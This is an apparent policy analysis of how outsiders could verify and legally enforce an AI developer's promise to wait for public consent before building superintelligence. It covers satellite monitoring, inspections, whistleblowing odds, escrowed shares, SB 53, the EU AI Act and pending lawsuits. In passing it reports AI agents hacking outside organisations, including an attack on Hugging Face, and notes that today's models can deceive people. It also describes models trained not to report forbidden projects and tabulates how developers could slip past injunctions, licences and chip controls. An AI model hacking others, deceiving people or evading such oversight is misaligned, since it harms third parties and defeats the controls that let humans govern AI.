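Outsiders can use satellites to check a register without anyone's permission. The research group Epoch AI used them to study a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put the site's capacity at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

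Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the size of a building's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can use. The analysts combined this with information about Huawei's chips to estimate the computing power. They also worked out which buildings were running. In March 2026 Building 4 had cooling towers, but no water vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the building, so the analysts judged that it was not yet working at full capacity. By 12 May cars were parked outside, and the tower fans showed the coloured smears that moving objects leave in some satellite pictures. For Building 2, they relied on a local government notice from September and allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

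Epoch AI's estimate depends on assumptions that satellite images can't confirm. One is that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported average for the area. If all of them were in use, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, 26,000 more than estimated. The extra capacity could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about 11 hours.

Satellites also can't show what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a "know your customer" scheme, in which companies that supply or rent out computing power must establish who is using it. Horinger was also a public project, and an official ceremony marked the start of work there in 2023. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders can measure a known data centre, but much weaker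 evidence that they could find a hidden one.

How easily a computing cluster can be found depends mostly on its size. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates for foreign inspectors, along with how long each cluster would need to perform 10^24 operations.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering | Satellite images | Power monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
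| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some use | Little use |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Little use | Little use |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Little use | Little use |

The largest data centres use as much electricity as a small city and need transmission lines that are visible even in commercial satellite images. A government might disguise one as an aluminium smelter, which uses similar amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to the smelters. A cluster of 1,000 chips is much easier to hide, yet it would exceed the draft's limit in less than two weeks. Inspectors would have to find it through sales records, smugglers and informants.

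### Inspecting a suspected site

If a government suspects a hidden project, the MIRI draft would let it request a "challenge inspection". The accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime other governments could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. A 24-hour delay is too short to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, but it may be long enough to send a model's weights out by cable or delete the records of a training run.

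The larger problem is that, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. They modelled the inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes to stop it. But their draft requires unanimous approval from a council whose first members are the United States and China. The Soviet Union had a similar veto at the UN Security Council.

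Under the draft, both powers would keep spying on each other with satellites, intercepted messages and informants. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. A government that vetoed an inspection would also look guilty. But intelligence services seldom publish what they know, so this monitoring would reassure governments more than the public.

A suspected violation is dangerous if countries haven't agreed how to handle it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan lets each country destroy the other's most valuable computers but offers no procedure for trying to settle the dispute first. It suggests that the result could be regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The MIRI draft does somewhat better. It requires an accused country to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within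 five days, before the council takes up the dispute.

### Better algorithms on ordinary hardware

The most serious weakness of any system that counts chips is that algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that they have improved about threefold a year, so each year a developer needs only a third as many operations to train an equally capable model. After three years at this rate, the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could train a model in 27 days that would take them two years today.

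Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven. Magic's unusually efficient training run of 2026 used only about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s could have performed that run in less than four months if the model fitted into their memory. The MIRI draft would require approval for such a run, but its register would not include those chips.

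The draft's limits on research would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions, perhaps tens of millions, know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention. Inspectors also couldn't detect research done on paper.

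A leading company can use the same algorithms as a small hidden project on thousands of times as many chips, so small hidden projects are probably not the main danger at first. They become more dangerous the longer the leaders wait. If a public decision takes a year, a small group might need a third of the computing power it needed at the start. If the public says no and the leaders stop for five years, the group might need less than a two-hundredth of the original amount.

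### How likely an insider is to speak out

People who work on a hidden project can reveal it however few chips it uses. Suppose that n people know about the project and that each has a probability p of speaking out while it lasts. If they decide independently, the chance that they all stay silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one speaks out is therefore:

chance of disclosure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

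| Insiders | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A project with 500 insiders seems almost impossible to keep secret, even if each is 99% likely to stay silent. Legal protection and a safe place to report would make the biggest difference in a smaller group. With 50 insiders, increasing each person's chance of disclosing the project from 1% to 5% raises the chance that at least one does from 39% to 92%.

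Automated AI research weakens this check by reducing n. David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of computing power to build a leading model. With 150 insiders and p at 1%, the chance of disclosure is 78%. If AI systems did most of the work and only ten people had to know, the chance would fall to 10%. The company could also choose the ten people it trusted most, which would lower p. Each of the ten would have to be 37% likely to speak out to restore the 99% chance that came with 500 insiders.

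The AI systems that replaced the staff would not make up for the loss of people who could report forbidden projects. A developer could train a model to report such projects to an outside body, but could also train it not to. A thousand copies of the same model would probably all behave the same way, so they would be closer to one extra insider than to a thousand.

Human insiders don't decide independently either. They hear the same explanations from the same managers, and they may all own shares in the company. Suppose there is an even chance that the company's lawyers convince everyone the project is legal, and nobody speaks out. Otherwise, each person has a 2% chance of speaking out. Each person's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of disclosure with 500 insiders falls from 99% to 50%, and hiring more people would not raise it. People may also stay silent because they expect somebody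 else to speak. If that cut each person's chance from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of disclosure with 500 insiders would be only 39%, the same as with 50 insiders at the original rate.

Biopreparat kept its main secret from the public for well over a decade despite having tens of thousands of employees, though many of them may not have known what their work was for. The formula also doesn't account for whether anyone will believe the person who speaks out. An insider's report is most useful when inspectors can act on it, because they can learn from it which of a thousand ordinary buildings to search.

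### What exists in late 2026

By December 2026, outsiders had tried several ways of checking declared projects and measuring known data centres, but the methods for finding hidden projects were still mainly proposals.

| Method | Tried by December 2026 | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | METR's report on four companies and its three-week embedded exercise; Anthropic's first embedded evaluators | Audits in which the company cannot choose what to black out |
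| Reports on internal deployment | OpenAI's own figures on research by AI agents | Common measures, and auditors who check the logs |
| Total research transparency | Nothing on this scale | Plan A's shared research centres and public records |
| Chip registers | Private estimates of the world's total computing power | A compulsory register and monitoring of factories |
| Data centre monitoring | Satellite studies such as the one of Horinger | Permanent foreign inspectors and repeated computations |
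| Challenge inspections | None for AI | The MIRI draft's procedure |
| Whistleblowing | Individual employees who spoke publicly | A protected international channel for reports |

Governments would need time to introduce some of these methods even if they agreed on them tomorrow. Scher and colleagues think chips that can reliably report their own use to a remote inspector are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be at the sites in person.

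A developer that wanted people to believe its promise could act without waiting for any government. It could list every chip it owned or rented, ask its suppliers to confirm the list, and give auditors the same access as its own staff.

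## What could make the promise legally binding

An auditor who finds that a developer has broken its promise can tell the public, but only someone with legal power can stop or punish the developer. Who has that power depends on the form the developer gives its promise. The forms below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

### A public statement

A promise that a developer announces is not a contract, because nobody has given the company anything in return. American courts sometimes enforce such a promise on behalf of someone who reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. But few members of the public could show that they acted on a company's promise not to build superintelligence.

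Consumer-protection law is more useful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer regulator, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A promise most clearly meets this test if the company never meant to keep it or was already breaking it. A company that keeps its promise for two years, publicly withdraws it and then starts building has probably not deceived anybody. Deception law therefore protects the secrecy clause much better than the consent clause, because a hidden project makes the company's statement false while people still believe it, but a company can openly refuse to wait for a vote without misleading anyone.

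The regulator would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and someone who wants help with spreadsheets may not care about it. The developer could remove this doubt by putting the promise in its advertisements and subscription terms, but it might be liable even without doing so. In 2002 the Supreme Court of California let an activist sue Nike over public statements about how workers were treated in its suppliers' factories, even though the statements weren't about the shoes themselves. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million.

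The federal remedy is slow. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it obtains an order and seeks a penalty if the company later breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking that order. A developer might build superintelligence in much less than seven years.

State attorneys general can ask for more at the start. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was. EPIC, a privacy group, reports that the state also wants the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance. In September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). According to Bot Mutiny's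 *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. A deception suit can therefore lead to a request to halt development. But Florida's case rests on claims about safety and harm to children, so it will not settle how a court would treat a broken promise to wait.

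A developer that wants to avoid being legally bound can word its promise weakly. A company that "aims" to seek public consent has promised very little, and a regulator would struggle to prove that it had no such aim.

### The "morally binding" Accord

Signing a statement jointly with other companies adds little legal force. The White House Accord of September 2026 includes controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company that signed the Accord and then ignored it would not break any law merely by doing so. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC, the federal agency best placed to act on a company's false public statements.

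The Accord could still matter in court. If a signer told customers that it was following the Accord when it was not, it might be deceiving them. If one of its models hurt somebody, the victim's lawyers could use the Accord as evidence of the precautions the company itself considered reasonable. Both arguments are difficult because the wording leaves each signer to decide what is safe. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes a passage that says "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

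### A company charter or trust

A company's legal charter is the document it files with a state government to define what it may do, and courts can enforce it. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which it promised to assist a rival that came close to AGI, is not such a document.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. OpenAI adopted this form in 2025 (Russell, *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*). Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or about $2 million worth in a listed company, sue directors for getting the balance wrong. This excludes customers and the public, and many of the investors who qualify would gain from superintelligence.

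Attorneys general have more power over OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. In *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, the consumer group Public Citizen urged California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI still deserved its non-profit status, partly because the company had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. A similar agreement could in principle cover training.

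Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees do not profit from owning shares and can choose most of the board. They could appoint directors who took the promise seriously. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without the trustees' agreement. Shareholders who badly wanted superintelligence could therefore stop the trustees from protecting the promise.

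A stronger design would put both clauses in the legal charter and give an independent trustee a special share with a veto over any change to them. If the company started a forbidden training run, the trustee could ask a Delaware court to stop it. The company could most easily escape the clauses by selling its models and chips to a new firm with an ordinary charter, so the trustee would also need a veto over such a sale.

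### Contracts and forfeited shares

Normally, only the parties to a contract and outsiders it is meant to benefit can sue over it, so the developer's choice of partner matters. Investors would make poor enforcers because courts usually award compensation for losses, and investors might have lost nothing if the breach made the company more valuable. Customers could claim their subscription fees back, but the sum would be trivial to a developer with superintelligence. Rivals have the best reason to look for a breach, but a contract between rivals raises problems under competition law.

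Employees are more promising because the developer needs them. Their contracts could let them refuse to work on a forbidden system, leave with all their shares and report what they knew. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements did the opposite by threatening former employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them.

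An independent foundation might be the best partner. It would have no stake in the company's success, and the contract could entitle it to ask a court to order the developer to keep its promise instead of paying compensation. The contract should also name who decides whether a breach has occurred. Microsoft and OpenAI faced a similar problem because Microsoft's rights under their partnership depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim that it had.

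The developer could also place something valuable in escrow in advance, with a neutral third party who would give it away if the developer broke its promise. American courts often refuse to enforce a penalty that is far out of proportion to the other side's loss, so a trust that already owns the property would probably be safer than a promise to pay later.

Shares suit this purpose better than cash because their value rises with whatever the developer gains by cheating. Suppose that a company is worth V₀ if it waits and V₁ if it breaks its promise, that a trustee holds a fraction s of its shares, and that the trustee has a probability q of discovering the breach and giving the shares away. Until then, the trustee holds the shares for their existing owners. On average, the owners gain nothing by cheating if the following holds:

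(1 − q × s) × V₁ < V₀

Suppose V₀ is $2 trillion, roughly the valuation in Anthropic's leaked prospectus, and q is 80%. The trustee then has to hold more than 25% of the shares to deter cheating that would raise the company's value to $2.5 trillion, and more than 62.5% if cheating would raise it to $4 trillion. Above $10 trillion, even forfeiting the whole company would not be enough. Forfeiture can therefore discourage a developer from hiding a test result or starting a run early, but probably not from taking the last step to superintelligence.

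### California's frontier AI law

A statute lets the state punish a developer that never agreed to any penalty. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also comes closer than other American laws to enforcing a developer's own promises. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks.

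California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer could therefore give the promise some legal force by writing it into its framework. The secrecy clause and the stop line would fit well, because both help to manage catastrophic risk. A court might decide that a public vote does not help to manage that risk, and that the law does not cover that part of the framework.

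The developer could easily escape the promise in two ways. It may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could also break the promise and pay the $1 million penalty. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every twenty minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a member of the public could not sue if the attorney general chose not to.

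SB 53 gives the public little information about systems that a company keeps internal. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. The developer sends summaries of the risks from internal use to a state emergency office, normally every three months, but the office keeps them confidential. State officials could therefore know about a dangerous internal system without the public knowing.

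The ban on false statements is more useful for the secrecy clause. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A developer that denied having a dangerous internal model could be liable even if it had never released the model. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

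Employees who work on serious safety risks may report them to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the developer may not retaliate. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains that large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. A court can order a developer to stop retaliating, and an appeal does not suspend that order. But the law does not protect an employee who goes straight to a newspaper, or one who reports a secret project that breaks no law and poses no catastrophic danger. Putting the promise in the framework would help with such projects too, because breaking the framework would then be a violation that employees could report.

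Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and removed assessments of internal models from the public reports, according to a California Assembly analysis. Anthropic supported the bill.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has much larger fines than California's law and a threshold one-tenth as high. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It also has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

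The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with revenue of $6.7 billion a quarter, 3% is about $800 million, or 800 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it.

None of these duties requires public consent, and the Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could plausibly argue that a superintelligence it used only for its own research was outside the law. Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts already disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations.

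### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much stricter federal bill on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

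This definition covers far more than the promise does. A system that matched people in many fields without surpassing them would qualify, and some of the leading models of late 2026 arguably do. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Today's models can deceive people, so the legality of existing products would depend heavily on how officials interpret those words.

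A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban with advice from a board of experts. Developers would submit plans to the department before building advanced systems and need its approval before releasing them. All development of advanced AI would pause until the department had written its rules. An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, this means the company would have to dissolve and stop doing business permanently.

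Sanders has presented the bill as a way to hold companies to promises they have already made. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. It also quotes him saying that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future". But the ban would be permanent, and the summary mentions no public vote. If a majority came to want superintelligence, it would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law.

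The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but the bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump could veto a new version.

An earlier U.S. Senate bill would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine them at least $1 million for each day they disobeyed. Legisletter's *S. 2938* records that the bill went to a committee in September 2025 and lists no later action. The fine has no upper limit, which makes it better than California's capped one, but the $1 million minimum is little more than 1% of OpenAI's daily revenue.

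Developers have also asked for federal law, though not this one. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing and speed limits, and an OpenAI spokesman told Walker and Lotz that the company wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". Neither proposal would give the public a vote. Cappelletti reports that some employees go further and support the Sanders bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself.

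### A treaty

A treaty can reach rivals abroad, which no American statute can do reliably. But treaties bind governments, so each country usually needs its own law before it can punish a company. The United States, for example, joined the ban on biological weapons in 1975 but did not make violations by private persons a specific crime until 1990.

Other governments can respond to a breach of a treaty with sanctions, or take the matter to the International Court of Justice if both sides accept its authority. But a government can often escape its obligations by withdrawing, as North Korea did when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It tested a bomb three years later. A treaty on superintelligence would need a notice period long enough for other countries to act before the departing country could finish training a superintelligent system.

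### When punishment comes too late

Most of these penalties work only if courts still function after the breach. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody could enforce them. If it obeyed its maker, the company might become too powerful for any court to control. If there were an even chance that the courts could still act, q in the escrow example with a gain from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion would fall from 80% to 40%, and the trustee would have to hold more than 50% of the shares instead of more than 25%.

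Compensation would also fall short in a smaller disaster. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, a system that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of harm. A $2 trillion company could pay out its entire value and cover less than a sixth of that.

Lawsuits after the event work much better when the damage is limited. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI, brought under a California computer crime law, over its models' attack on Hugging Face. A court can estimate the cost of such an attack and order the company to pay. Courts could likewise punish a developer for missing a reporting deadline, misleading an auditor or crossing its notice line without telling anyone, since none of these creates a superintelligence by itself. The heaviest practical penalties should therefore apply to these early breaches.

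### Stopping a breach beforehand

An injunction, a licence or control over chips can stop a developer before it builds anything dangerous.

| Remedy | Who acts | What has to happen first | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A judge | Somebody learns of the project and sues in time | Hide the project or move it abroad |
| Licence | A regulator | The developer applies and waits for permission | Build without applying, or understate what the system will do |
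| Control of chips | Suppliers or inspectors | Somebody decides that the developer has crossed its stop line | Use hidden chips or more efficient methods |

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups asked for the broadest injunction so far. They want a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices the groups call unlawful, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that can escape control. The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

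The law's main remedy for private plaintiffs is an order to stop, which suits this purpose. But plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes do so by proving that it diverted staff to deal with the practice. It will be harder to persuade a judge that building superintelligence is already illegal when no statute says so. A judge may well prefer to leave that decision to legislators. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of 13 November.

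The complaint uses executives' own warnings as evidence, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly. If the plaintiffs win on that basis, other executives may become less frank about danger, which would undermine the secrecy clause. The companies also face opposite pressure from a separate lawsuit, which accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

A developer that wanted to be legally bound could settle such a case by accepting a court order. Florida's attorney general has invited Altman to do nearly that, saying he could join the state's request if he meant what he said about slowing down. Breaking the order would be contempt of court, for which a judge can impose daily fines or jail. The order would bind the developer more tightly than any promise it made alone, though the parties could later ask the judge to change it.

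A licensing requirement puts the burden on the developer, which may not start training until a regulator agrees. Any delay therefore postpones the training, whereas a plaintiff seeking an injunction has to act before the training ends. To enforce the consent clause, the law could forbid the regulator to issue a licence until the public had voted. A regulator that depended on the industry for its staff and information might still approve every application.

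Control of chips is the only one of these remedies that could physically stop a developer that ignored a judge. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, SB 1047, a state bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the training of an advanced model. In March 2026, Sanders proposed a blunter measure in the U.S. Senate, a halt to building new data centres until Congress passed a law on AI safety. Developers could still use the data centres they already had. A developer could voluntarily adopt a shutdown mechanism like SB 1047's by signing contracts that required its cloud suppliers to cut it off when an independent panel declared a breach, but this would do little to restrain a company that owned its data centres.

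### An illustrative commitment

The following text is an illustration, not a legal draft. It assumes that an independent trustee has agreed to hold the shares and appoint an expert panel, and that an annex defines the notice line and the stop line.

> We will not train or internally use any system beyond the stop line until it has been approved by a majority of our country's voters, making up at least 40% of the electorate, and by a majority of an independent worldwide sample of adults. We will tell the public 30 days before training any system that we expect to cross the notice line. Auditors appointed by the trustee may inspect all our chips, records and staff. The trustee holds 25% of our shares. If its panel finds a breach, the trustee will give the shares to a public fund and may ask a court to halt our work. We may leave the consent terms only after the panel has confirmed that a rival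 has crossed the stop line and we have given the public 30 days' notice. The disclosure terms never end. All these terms bind our affiliates and successors, and we may not change them without the trustee's consent.

The exit clause is the weakest part of the promise, because it lets the developer stop waiting as soon as any rival does. If six rivals are each 90% likely to wait, there is a 47% chance that at least one will not. Removing the clause would solve that problem, but fear of rivals led Anthropic to abandon its own promise to pause, and few developers would probably sign a stricter one.
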